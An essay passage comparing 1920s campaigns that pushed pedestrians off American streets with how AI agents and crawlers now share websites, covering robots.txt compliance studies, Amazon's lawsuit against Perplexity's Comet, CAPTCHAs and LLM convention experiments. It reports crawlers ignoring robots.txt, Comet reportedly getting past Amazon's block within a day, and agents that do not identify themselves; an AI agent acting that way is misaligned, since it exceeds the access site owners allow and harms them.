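John Hertz, president of Chicago's Yellow Cab Company, said "We are living in a motor age" and thought city people needed an education to match. A car dealer wrote in 1920 that streets were for vehicles and sidewalks for pedestrians. Norton quotes both men to show how motordom appealed to modernity.

Their argument also had some physics behind it. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and brakes at four-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity needs about 30 feet to stop from ten miles per hour, but more than 100 feet from twenty-five. At the lower speed he can usually avoid hitting someone who steps out anywhere. At the higher speed he often can't, while the walker can still stop within a pace or two. So a city that wants faster cars must keep walkers out of their way or accept more deaths. If everyone crosses at a few marked places, drivers know where to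 look and can go faster in between.

Separation makes walkers' trips longer, though. Someone halfway along a 400-foot block who wants to reach the shop directly opposite has to walk 200 feet to the corner and 200 feet back, which takes about a minute and a half. A driver who goes 25 miles per hour instead of 10 saves about three and a half minutes per mile. Whether the city as a whole gains depends on how many people walk and how many drive. Motorists were still a minority when motordom began to make this case, so most people who had to change their habits got little in return except, perhaps, safety.

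### From painted lines to ridicule

Cities first tried to control pedestrians with rules. In 1912 Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a web page that summarises articles on the subject. When police there tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. From about 1915 other cities painted crossing lines on the road, but most pedestrians ignored them. New York police arrested small boys who played in the street, but stopped because the arrests frightened the children and angered their parents. An Illinois judge struck down a city's requirement that walkers use crosswalks or cross at right angles.

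Angry walkers called fast drivers "joy riders" and "speed maniacs", and motorists answered with "jay walker". A *jay* was a country bumpkin, so a *jay walker* was somebody who did not know how to walk in a city. Norton points out that jay walkers in a 1911 Kansas City cartoon mostly got in the way of other people on foot, whereas motorists used the word for people who got in the way of cars. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed mid-block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

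Factory owners had already used ridicule to shift some of the blame for accidents onto careless workers. Their safety posters featured Otto Nobetter, a fool who maimed himself every week. Motordom saw a similar opportunity in cities' "safety weeks", many of which had featured parade floats showing cars as demons and posters of mothers holding limp children. Local car businesses usually supported the campaigns and helped spread the word "jaywalker" through them. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In 1920, San Francisco's organisers pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms. In New York, a clown let a slow Model T bump him from behind again and again while the crowd laughed.

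Boy Scouts did much of the teaching. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, they gave pedestrians who cut corners cards explaining that this had been all right "when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous. Two years later, campaigners gave out 600,000 cards in New York City. One Michigan couple collected about fifteen cards by crossing wherever they were not supposed to. Other people tried to turn the insult "jaywalker" around with "jay driver", and the American Automobile Association (AAA) paid $25 for the word "flivverboob" for bad motorists. Neither word caught on. Norton suggests that "jay driver" lacked a sponsor as powerful as motordom, and that a man in a fast modern car was hard to picture as a bumpkin.

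### Los Angeles, 1925

The Los Angeles police banned walking in the roadway, and the Automobile Club of Southern California paid for signs against jaywalking, although the traffic code did not contain the word. Most people ignored both at first, as in other cities. In 1922 the club joined other groups in a Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Electric railways had representatives on it, but car interests dominated, and its president was the top regional salesman for the car maker Studebaker. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a new ordinance.

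McClintock told the press that the old rule of equal rights to the roadway "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation". His ordinance, in force from January 1925, required downtown pedestrians to cross only at crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Where there were no signals, pedestrians could raise a hand to stop the cars, but people were afraid to use this right.

The ordinance's backers persuaded the city to delay enforcement while they prepared the public. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club arranged for every radio station in the city to broadcast talks on the new rules each night for a week. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them. Most people grinned and hurried back to the curb, where a crowd was watching. Avoiding fines also kept cases away from judges who might have upheld pedestrians' old right to the road. Serious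 enforcement came months later, and by the following winter a reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals.

Lefferts told a national safety convention in 1927 that ridicule from fellow citizens worked better than any other method. Other cities copied the ordinance, and schools taught children the same lesson. In Detroit, 1,300 pupils watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to a week of washing blackboards.

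The campaign also gave walkers pedestrian tunnels near schools. The club proposed a bond issue to build them, voters approved it, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children and kept traffic moving, but Norton observes that people also learned from them that walkers did not belong in the street.

### Who supplied the news and ran the traffic office

The obvious objection is that the people who gained from the new norm also supplied much of the evidence for it. When the *Chicago Tribune* refused to name any make of car in its columns around 1910, the city's dealers all withdrew their advertising at once. Roy Chapin, a founder of the Hudson Motor Company, recalled that the paper quickly gave in and had been "very decent" ever since. The *Washington Star* often printed articles by AAA staff under the names of its own reporters.

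Car makers went further after the Cincinnati vote on speed governors frightened them. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major manufacturers except Ford, set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in forms with details of local accidents, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent back statistics and safety advice. George Graham, the manufacturer in charge, announced before the first forms had come back that pedestrians would turn out to be at fault in most accidents.

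Norton reports that careful readers noticed a change within months. By November 1924 the New York magistrate Bruce Cobb complained that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected that this was a "smoke screen" for motordom's own failings. Cobb knew that the totals depended on who assigned the blame for each accident. If a car going thirty miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street, one clerk can blame a careless pedestrian and another can blame speeding.

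In 1925 Washington's commissioners made M. O. Eldridge, an executive at the motoring club AAA, the city's traffic director, although critics had warned that such a person might see only the driver's side. Eldridge used the word "jaywalker" in an official order and wanted police to send offenders back to the curb in front of bystanders. While he was on holiday, his deputy, I. C. Moller, dropped the word, saying that the office's job was to protect people, not humiliate them. Eldridge accepted this when he returned but ordered arrests, and police soon arrested 83 people. The judge found all 45 who came to court guilty, then let them go once they had joined a "Careful Walkers' Club" that he founded on the spot.

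This evidence shows that motordom tried hard to influence the rules and the news, and in several places succeeded. It is weaker evidence of how much these efforts affected the outcome. Norton himself cautions that nobody can prove advertising shaped editorial policy at the *Los Angeles Times*, which may simply have agreed with its readers.

### Did the public choose?

The historian Scott Bottles argued in his 1987 book on Los Angeles that "the public decided" to make room for cars as an alternative to mass transit. He thought that in a country that prizes individual choice and free markets, city transport was bound to follow what people wanted to drive. Norton replies that car buyers, however many, could not by themselves turn a crowded street into a motor road, because somebody had to persuade or force everyone else to leave it.

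Considerable evidence supports Bottles. Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors by a huge margin, Los Angeles voters agreed to pay for the tunnels, and Lefferts said that a "motor-minded" population was easy to persuade. But Bottles asked whether people preferred cars to streetcars, and a family could prefer a car and still want its children to be able to play outside. Nobody offered voters both, except perhaps in Cincinnati, where they would have had to accept slower cars.

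The campaigns may also have mattered less than Norton suggests, because fear would have cleared the streets anyway. Norton accepts that frightened walkers limited their own use of the road. Britain offers a rough test, since it never made crossing away from a crosswalk a general offence, yet British children also stopped playing in busy roads. The traffic itself was probably the main reason people left the streets. Motordom's campaign seems instead to have changed whom people blamed when a car hit someone, which affected jury verdicts, police work and street design for decades. This change mattered because many of the victims were young. Norton estimates that half of the pedestrians killed in the 1920s were under eighteen (University of Virginia, 2006).

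### Rebuilding websites for agents

An AI agent that uses an ordinary website has to work with pages designed for people. It can look at a screenshot, which leaves out anything hidden in a menu, or read the page's code, which is full of material it doesn't need. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code of one page can exceed a million *tokens*, the word fragments that AI models read. At $2 per million tokens, a twenty-step task that involves reading a page of that size at each step costs about $40.

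They propose an *agentic web interface*, a version of the site meant only for agents. A shop's interface would let an agent sort a list of shoes by price in one action, without finding and clicking a menu. It would send small copies of pictures and leave out animations. The site could give the agent fewer powers than its user has, and require the user's confirmation before the agent deleted an account. A queue would limit how many agents could be on the site at once, so that pages stayed fast for people.

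This proposal is much kinder to people than motordom's plan. Human visitors would keep the ordinary pages, so it resembles building a separate road more than clearing the street. It would also help agents. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), which presents VOIX, a framework that lets sites declare what agents can do on them, cites an experiment in which agents did better when they combined browsing with direct requests than when they only browsed. Microsoft's NLWeb project encourages publishers to build entry points for agents, and *Agentic Web* (2025) predicts that these will reduce the need for unreliable scraping.

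Site owners would have to pay to build and maintain a second interface. Lù and colleagues think that owners would save on servers and that coding agents could do much of the building. That may be right for a site that already struggles with automated traffic, but it is less convincing for a newspaper or a shop that depends on advertisements. An interface with only what the agent needs would leave out the advertisements, so the owner would be paying to serve visitors who bring in less money.

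Owners might also neglect the human version once most of their business came through the one for agents. Jane Jacobs, quoted by Norton, wrote of American streets around 1960 that "all but the most minimum pedestrian needs are gradually and steadily sacrificed". Sidewalks still existed, but engineers designed streets with drivers in mind.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

Site owners who don't want to adapt can ask machines to stay away, and robots.txt has been the usual way to do so since 1994. The file only states a preference, but that mattered little while search engines sent readers in return for the pages they copied. That exchange has become worse for publishers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of the Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked a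 source cited in the summary 1% of the time. The study doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, since they may appear more often on questions that need less reading.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey a site's robots.txt file by changing the file on one busy university website every two weeks. The first version contained almost no restrictions. Later versions set a thirty-second wait between pages, then limited bots to one part of the site, and finally disallowed the whole site, with exemptions for eight bots, mostly from search engines. The table gives the share of requests that complied.

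| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the permitted part | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Crawlers for AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Crawlers collecting AI training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers run without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types together | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Obedience fell as the requests became stricter. The 62% figure for the thirty-second delay overstates obedience, because many bots already waited that long between pages before anyone asked them to. The 26% figure for the ban may understate how well operators as a group comply. A bot that obeys a ban has little reason to make many requests, so disobedient bots weigh more in the average. That weighting is right for the site owner, who pays for every request.

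Named crawlers complied much more often than anonymous ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training-data crawlers complied fully with the total ban, while the crawler from ByteDance, which had made no promise to comply, almost never did. Browsers run without a screen, which scrapers often use to avoid identifying themselves, ignored nearly all the rules. Some of the bad behaviour under famous names came from impostors. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises other studies with mixed results, one of which found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. One would expect this pattern from a norm. Lefferts's whistles worked because a crowd could see who had broken the rule, and a company with a reputation to protect is exposed in the same way.

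Site owners increasingly ask AI crawlers to stay out. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on these crawlers covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023, but over 5% a year later, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The paper recommends that site owners also be able to publish terms for consent and payment. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a similar system that answers a crawler's request by quoting a price. Charging would make the machine's owner pay for the space it uses, but it works only if the site can recognise the machine and refuse entry. A large publisher can afford that and has something to sell. A small site may depend on search engines to be found at all, and *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's view that such sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing readers.

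### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal fight over whether a site has to admit agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. By Amazon's account, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within a day. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon said trespass using code was no less unlawful than trespass using a lockpick, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying".

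Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes the temporary order it won against Comet in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network, and overturned it on 4 August.

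The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and the statute is about people, so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the statute would expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading.

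MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also said a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Hertz and the Chicago dealers would have agreed with that reasoning. But the court ruled narrowly. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may still set terms of service for its customers.

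On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint in the district court, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals judges. The ruling covered only the facts then before the judges, so the allegation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

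Amazon is an unusual pedestrian in this comparison, because it is one of the largest companies in the world, has its own shopping agents, and says that rival agents bypass the personalised pages it has built to sell things. Its demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable. It compares them to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its power to exclude agents is more troubling, because a dominant shop could use that power to make customers shop in the way that earns the shop the most.

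If sites rely mainly on contract terms to keep agents out, the shopper may be the one who has broken the rules. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, sees problems either way, since sites need to be able to turn away hostile visitors, but people should not have to read every site's terms before letting software help them. A shopper who used an agent where the terms forbid it would be somewhat like the Los Angeles jaywalker, though a shop would be enforcing the rule.

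### Volunteers who read what agents write

Much of the world's software depends on free programs that volunteers maintain. Anyone can send them a bug report or a proposed change, and somebody has to read it. This worked when a plausible report took effort to write. An AI system can now write one in seconds, but a person may still need half an hour to see that it is wrong. If one report in twenty describes a real fault, a volunteer could spend ten hours finding it.

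Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He ended the project's cash rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after months of complaining about worthless reports written with AI. Many of these came from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer, not from agents acting alone, but they are just as much of a burden to read. AI is also part of the remedy. In 2025, skilled researchers using AI tools sent the project reports that led to dozens of fixes.

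Maintainers can adapt by refusing reports from strangers, requiring people to disclose the use of AI, or using AI to sort incoming reports. All of these take time, and refusing strangers also shuts out honest beginners. Sending a report takes almost no effort, so the sender has little reason to check it first. A small deposit, returned if the report was made in good faith, would shift some of the burden back to the sender, though it would also deter people without money to spare.

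### Proving that one is human

A *CAPTCHA* is a puzzle that a website asks visitors to solve before it lets them in, such as picking out the squares that contain a bicycle. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which AI systems easily solve these puzzles, which were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Lù and colleagues observe that websites have responded with harder puzzles, which shut out some people as well. Those with poor sight or little practice with computers suffer most. The Bamberg figures quoted earlier suggest that people also lose out when detection software works in the background without asking them anything.

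Requiring people to solve a puzzle before they can read a page is the online adaptation closest to the crosswalk rules. In both cases, people who used a space freely before the machines came now have to show that they are allowed in it. Walkers got a somewhat safer crossing in return, but someone who solves a puzzle gets only the page they could have read before. Without the puzzle, though, bots might make the site slower or take it offline.

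*Proof of work* replaces the puzzle with a short calculation that the visitor's computer does before the page loads. A reader barely notices a half-second delay, but a crawler that wants a million pages needs about 139 hours of computing. The method favours people with new computers, because the same calculation may take several seconds on an old phone. It also does little to stop an agent that needs only three pages. Lù and colleagues suggest that a site could ask for a passkey or a fingerprint when it needs to tell the user from his agent. That is easier than a puzzle, but it could make casual reading less anonymous if sites demanded it everywhere.

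### Who writes the standards

Car interests dominated the commission that gave Los Angeles its traffic ordinance, and no pedestrians' organisation appears in Norton's account of it. The web's standards come from more open bodies, but the companies that run the machines are well represented in them. The Internet Engineering Task Force made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022. Three employees of Google, which runs one of the world's largest crawlers, wrote the document with Martijn Koster, who had devised the file. In December 2025 Anthropic handed its Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI assistants to reach outside services, to a new foundation whose leading members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

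This is partly unavoidable, because crawler operators know how the machines work and a standard they won't adopt is worthless. The task force also lets anyone join its discussions, which Eldridge's traffic office did not. But following a technical working group takes months, and a company can pay an engineer to do it while the owner of a small site or a volunteer maintainer cannot.

Lù and colleagues say that website developers and end users should help design agentic web interfaces. But they would have a working group of machine learning experts set the standard, and leave website developers to implement and maintain it. McClintock was also an expert, and pedestrians had to follow his ordinance.

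Disabled people would be especially useful members of such a group because they have interests on both sides. A blind person may rely on an agent to fill in a form that a screen reader can't handle, and Lù and colleagues warn that strict enforcement of robots.txt would treat that agent like any mass crawler. The same person may be unable to solve the puzzle a site uses to keep crawlers out.

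## The view that right-of-way conventions should grow from use

People who hold the fifth view think that workable rules about who goes first usually grow out of practice. Drivers meet at the same corners thousands of times, learn what the others tend to do, and eventually all expect the same thing. Legislators mostly write down a custom that already exists. The Los Angeles traffic ordinance, by contrast, was written by Miller McClintock for a commission, and the city's walkers then had to learn it. If the fifth view is right, a government that doesn't know how AI agents should share websites and booking systems can wait, because agents that keep getting in each other's way will settle on some order, and any earlier rule would be a guess.

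### Customs that need no police

This theory usually starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. For Lewis, a regular behavior is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to, and everyone prefers that the last person follow it once the rest do. There must also be another regular behavior that could have worked just as well. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Keeping right on an American road meets these conditions.

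Young (1996) argues in *The Economics of Convention* that conventions often build up from precedents. A driver who has met fifty carts on the right expects to meet the next one there, and by keeping right himself he sets a precedent for somebody else. To show how much trouble the custom saves, Young asks readers to imagine two drivers getting out to negotiate every time they met.

In *Spontaneous Order*, the economist Robert Sugden (1989) points out that British drivers often break traffic laws. They leave seat belts undone and sound their horns at night, and some drive drunk despite heavy penalties. Yet even the drunk drivers usually keep left. Fear of prosecution can't be the main reason they follow this custom, since it doesn't keep them sober. They keep left because other cars would hit them if they didn't.

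Norms, unlike conventions, usually depend on other people's disapproval. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, adds that people also obey some norms when nobody is watching, because they would think less of themselves otherwise. He accepts that law can shape norms as well as adopt existing ones. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise argues that governments sometimes drive a change in norms. The fifth view is therefore a claim about what usually happens and who should act first.

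### The crossing game

Two cars approach a crossroads, and each driver can keep going or slow down. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, uses this situation to explain how priority rules arise. In simplified numbers, going first is worth 2 to a driver, and a collision is worth −10 to each driver.

| Your choice | The other driver goes | The other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 2 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 |

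In Sugden's own version, it is worse if both drivers slow down than if only one does, because they still have to settle who goes. The version here omits this to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose there is no rule, and the other driver goes with probability *p*. If you go, you can expect −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 − 12*p*. If you yield, you get 0. Going is better than yielding when *p* is below one in six, so more drivers will go when *p* is below that level and fewer when it is above. Drivers who learn from experience therefore end up going one time in six. When two of them meet, they collide one time in 36 and both stop 25 times in 36. Each averages 0, the same as a driver who always yields.

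Now suppose the driver on the right goes first. There are no collisions. The driver on the right gets 2 and the other gets 0, so someone who is on the right half the time averages 1. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because the driver on the left would get −10 by going and the driver on the right would give up 2 by stopping.

This rule can take hold without anyone proposing it. If drivers coming from the right happen to go one time in four instead of one in six, a driver on the left who goes expects 2 − 12/4, or −1, so he learns to yield. Once drivers on the left yield, those on the right can go every time. The custom arises by chance and could just as easily have favoured the left. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021), a paper on the origins of property, notes that in theory any difference between the two parties could settle such a contest, as long as it is unrelated to what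 each stands to win or lose.

A traffic signal decides who goes first, much like a coin toss that both drivers can see. Each driver gets a green light half the time, for an average payoff of 1. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf think that conventions in general work this way, with people matching their actions to a shared signal. A signal can also be fairer than priority to the right. Under that rule, a man who always comes in from the left on his way to work gets 0 every morning, while his neighbour who comes in from the right gets 2.

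### How the actual rules arose

The convention of keeping to one side of the road is the best evidence for the fifth view. Wagon drivers kept to one side or the other long before most governments regulated it. A 1792 Pennsylvania law required drivers to keep right on one turnpike, and Parliament made keeping left compulsory throughout Britain in 1835. These laws probably changed few drivers' habits. Different places also settled on different sides, as the theory predicts. Between the world wars, drivers in western Austria kept right while those in Vienna kept left, which was tolerable only as long as few people drove from one to the other.

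William Phelps Eno, a wealthy businessman who never learned to drive a car, wrote New York's first traffic code, which the police adopted in 1903. It told drivers to keep right, to signal with a hand or whip before turning or stopping, and to hold slow vehicles close to the kerb so that faster ones could pass. The last rule could hardly have grown from use. A carter driving slowly down the middle of the avenue delayed everyone behind him but lost nothing himself, so somebody had to make him move over.

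Priority to the right spread in the years around the First World War, in France and in many American states. Steamships had followed the same rule since the 1860s. The rule suits quiet roads, because both drivers can see who is on the right without a sign or a policeman. It fails in heavier traffic. If four cars reach a crossroads together, each has another on its right and none may go. Traffic on a busy avenue has to stop for every car that emerges from a lane. Where people drive on the right, cars entering a traffic circle come from the right of those already in it, so the cars in the circle must stop to let more in, until nobody can get out. Britain's traffic circles had also been locking up, and in 1966 it fixed this by requiring drivers to wait for those already on the roundabout.

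Cities dealt with busy avenues by creating *through streets*, where traffic from the side streets had to stop. Use alone might have produced something similar, since drivers on a side street learn to wait for a gap, but a stranger could not tell which street the locals treated as the main one. Only the city could put a stop sign at every corner. Electric signals, which Cleveland installed in 1914, also needed money and an owner. They needed police too, because a driver facing a red light on an empty street at midnight gains by ignoring it. Cities also had to agree on signs and colours, and the first national American manual on them appeared in 1935.

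Sweden shows how a convention can outlast its usefulness. Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. More than nine in ten Swedish drivers had cars built for right-hand traffic, so they sat by the kerb, where it was hard to see past the car in front before overtaking. Hardly anything favoured the left except that everyone was used to it. Yet no driver could start the change alone, because the first to move over would have met the others head on. In a referendum in 1955, 83% of voters chose to keep left. Parliament decided on the change anyway, and the whole country moved over at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove nervously, and later returned to their old level.

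A custom can also be worse than the alternative from the start. Young shows this with forms of money, and the same reasoning applies to the formats AI agents might use to talk to each other. Suppose format A gives an agent a benefit of 1, plus 5 if the other agent also uses it, while format B gives 4, plus 1 if shared. Everyone would be better off sharing A, which gives each agent 6 rather than 5. But an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to use either format expects 3.5 from A and 4.5 from B, so it picks B. The next agent then has more reason to pick B too, so use favours the format that is more useful before others adopt it.

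### When one party can kill the other

The drivers in the crossing game are equals because a collision hurts both, but a walker and a driver are unequal. Walkers in Los Angeles had the right to stop cars by raising a hand, but they seldom used it because they did not trust drivers to obey.

The game explains why. Suppose going first is still worth 2, but a collision is worth −1 to the driver and −100 to the walker, and each thinks the other is as likely to go as to yield. The driver who goes expects half of 2 minus half of 1, which is 0.5, so he goes. The walker who steps out expects half of 2 minus half of 100, which is −49, so he waits. Each then learns from the other's behaviour that he was right. Before long drivers always go and walkers always wait, and raising a hand doesn't change any of the numbers that lead them to do so.

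The result is still a stable custom, because neither side can do better by breaking it alone. The walker's compliance is evidence that he doesn't want to die, not that he thinks the custom fair. A historian who found everyone in Los Angeles waiting at the kerb in 1930 could easily mistake this for consent. Young warns that long-lasting norms "may come to be seen as right and necessary" although they are products of chance, and in this case the outcome did not even depend much on chance.

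Young also finds, more hopefully, that customs tend to drift towards compromise. Suppose landlords and tenants can sign a contract worth 5 to the landlord and 1 to the tenant, or one worth 3 to each, and get nothing if they disagree. When everyone uses the lopsided contract, tenants do better by holding out for the equal one once more than a quarter of landlords will sign it. When everyone uses the equal contract, landlords do better by pressing for the lopsided one only if more than three-eighths of tenants will accept it. The equal contract is harder to dislodge because people who get little from a custom risk little by defying it. But this depends on disagreement being equally bad for both sides. On the road it is much worse for the walker, who may be killed if he holds out against a driver.

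Walkers had the street before drivers did, but that did not protect them either. Sugden argues that people often settle contests over property by letting whoever already has a thing keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that this works if the holder is prepared to fight and the newcomer expects him to. Crowds in New York threw stones at cars in 1904, but walkers could not attack every car.

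The law could have changed which custom grew. If damages and prison had made a collision worth −100 to the driver too, he would also have expected −49 from going, and both parties would have hesitated. A raised hand would then have been useful for showing both of them who was to go, as a green light does. A fine for ignoring the hand would also work, if drivers expected to pay it. A driver gains 2 by going, so if police catch one offender in a hundred, the fine has to be worth more than 200. The custom that walkers should yield grew from use, but under rules about liability and punishment that somebody had chosen.

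### Simulated drivers that learned the rules of the road

Computer experiments can show what happens when drivers start with no rules. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars by trial and error. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost a point for hitting something or leaving the road, with small deductions for jerky driving and for the distance still to go. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner with a 50-metre range, and the researchers randomly disabled some beams to imitate glare or bad weather. Cars near a traffic signal also received a number for its state, with no indication of what the number meant.

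The cars still learned to stop for one state of the signal and go for another, and in runs with eight cars they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side. On a model of a real intersection, they gave priority to whichever car had arrived first about 85% of the time, although the researchers had not rewarded this directly. A car on its own had no need to obey the signal, but obedience rose as the road got more crowded and as the scanner got worse. Lanes also became clearer when a quarter or half of the scanner's beams failed, but when three-quarters failed, the cars learned poorly. Rules emerged where drivers needed them to make up for what they could not see, much as Sugden and Young would expect.

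The setting made cooperation easier, though, because all the cars ran on the same neural network, which was trained for their collective benefit. Real drivers, and agents from competing companies, have no such common purpose.

The cars also learned to look out for pedestrians, and most stayed more than six metres away from them. Pedestrians in Los Angeles fared worse, but the researchers had given theirs two protections that real ones lacked. The simulated pedestrians crossed at a constant speed whatever the cars did, so no driver could frighten them back to the kerb, and a car that hit one lost as much as it would have by hitting another car.

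### Language models that agree on a name

Most of today's AI agents run on *large language models*, which learn from text and usually respond to each other in words. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether such models form conventions. It used the *naming game*, in which two players each pick a name and gain if they match. In the experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs and chose from ten letters of the alphabet. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. It remembered only its last five meetings, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, all 24 agents had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

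The letter the agents settled on was partly the result of a bias. In one test with only Q and M to choose from, a model with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close to even. By its third meeting it picked M 56.3% of the time, and the group as a whole came to favour M. The researchers could not have found this bias by testing one agent alone. If agents developed their own order of priority on the web, a similar hidden bias might determine whom they let through.

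Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training text and reproduced its result instead of working anything out themselves. Flint Ashery and his co-authors answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the dynamics differ from model to model and can be genuinely collective.

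A later experiment gives each side some support. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with twelve downloadable models. Ten usually formed conventions. Six did so as fast as his method could detect, and in the five of these whose records he kept, the agents matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list they were given. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, the five needed 75 to 129 meetings but still settled on a single name, so part of the agreement had come from the list's order and part from a shared bias toward the same name. Even then they were far quicker than a standard simulation without language models, which typically takes about 2,000 meetings. The agents had much of their convention before they met because they shared the same training.

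This weakens the case for leaving agents to themselves. Bin Tareaf used small models, and frontier models may behave differently, but both he and Flint Ashery's team filled each group with copies of a single model. Agents from several companies meet on real websites, and their training may incline them towards different customs. The agreement could also be fragile. Bin Tareaf stopped one model's agents from forming any conventions just by presenting their character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence.

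A minority that refuses to follow an established custom can also overturn it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival letter. Depending on the model and the letters, the smallest minority that could convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67% of the group. Experiments with people have put this threshold at about 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven of his models, and none fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. The threshold was 20% for two of them and 30% or more for the other five.

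Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of agents needed to change a convention depends on both the old convention and the new one. In one case, 3% of the agents were enough to move the group from one word to another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. They also showed that a minority too small to impose its choice directly can sometimes succeed by first moving the group to a third option, though such routes were uncommon.

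In traffic, the stubborn minority would be a fleet of cars that never yields. A company with enough agents on a booking site could program them all to do the same, and the other agents might learn to give way. The custom would have grown from use even though the company chose it. The company would have an easier task than motordom had in the 1920s, because it would not need radio talks or Boy Scouts to spread the custom.

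The naming game also leaves out the hardest part of a crossing, which is that each driver would rather go first, whereas players of the game don't care which name they choose. A closer match is a repeated game in which two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants, and the fair solution is to take turns. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, rarely found this solution. Newer models may do better, but experiments in which agents agree on a letter show little about whether they would share a scarce resource fairly.

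### Two agents and one appointment

Suppose a dentist has one free appointment, at ten on Friday, and two patients have each told an agent to get it. This is the crossing game with the same payoffs. If both agents insist, the booking system cancels both requests and each patient wastes a morning sorting it out, for a payoff of −10 each. If one insists and the other looks elsewhere, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both hold back, both get 0.

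Without a rule, each agent insists one time in six. They clash in one case out of 36, and in 25 of the 36, or about 69%, both give way and nobody takes the appointment. Two drivers who have both stopped can try again, but a ten o'clock appointment on Friday goes unused if neither agent takes it in time.

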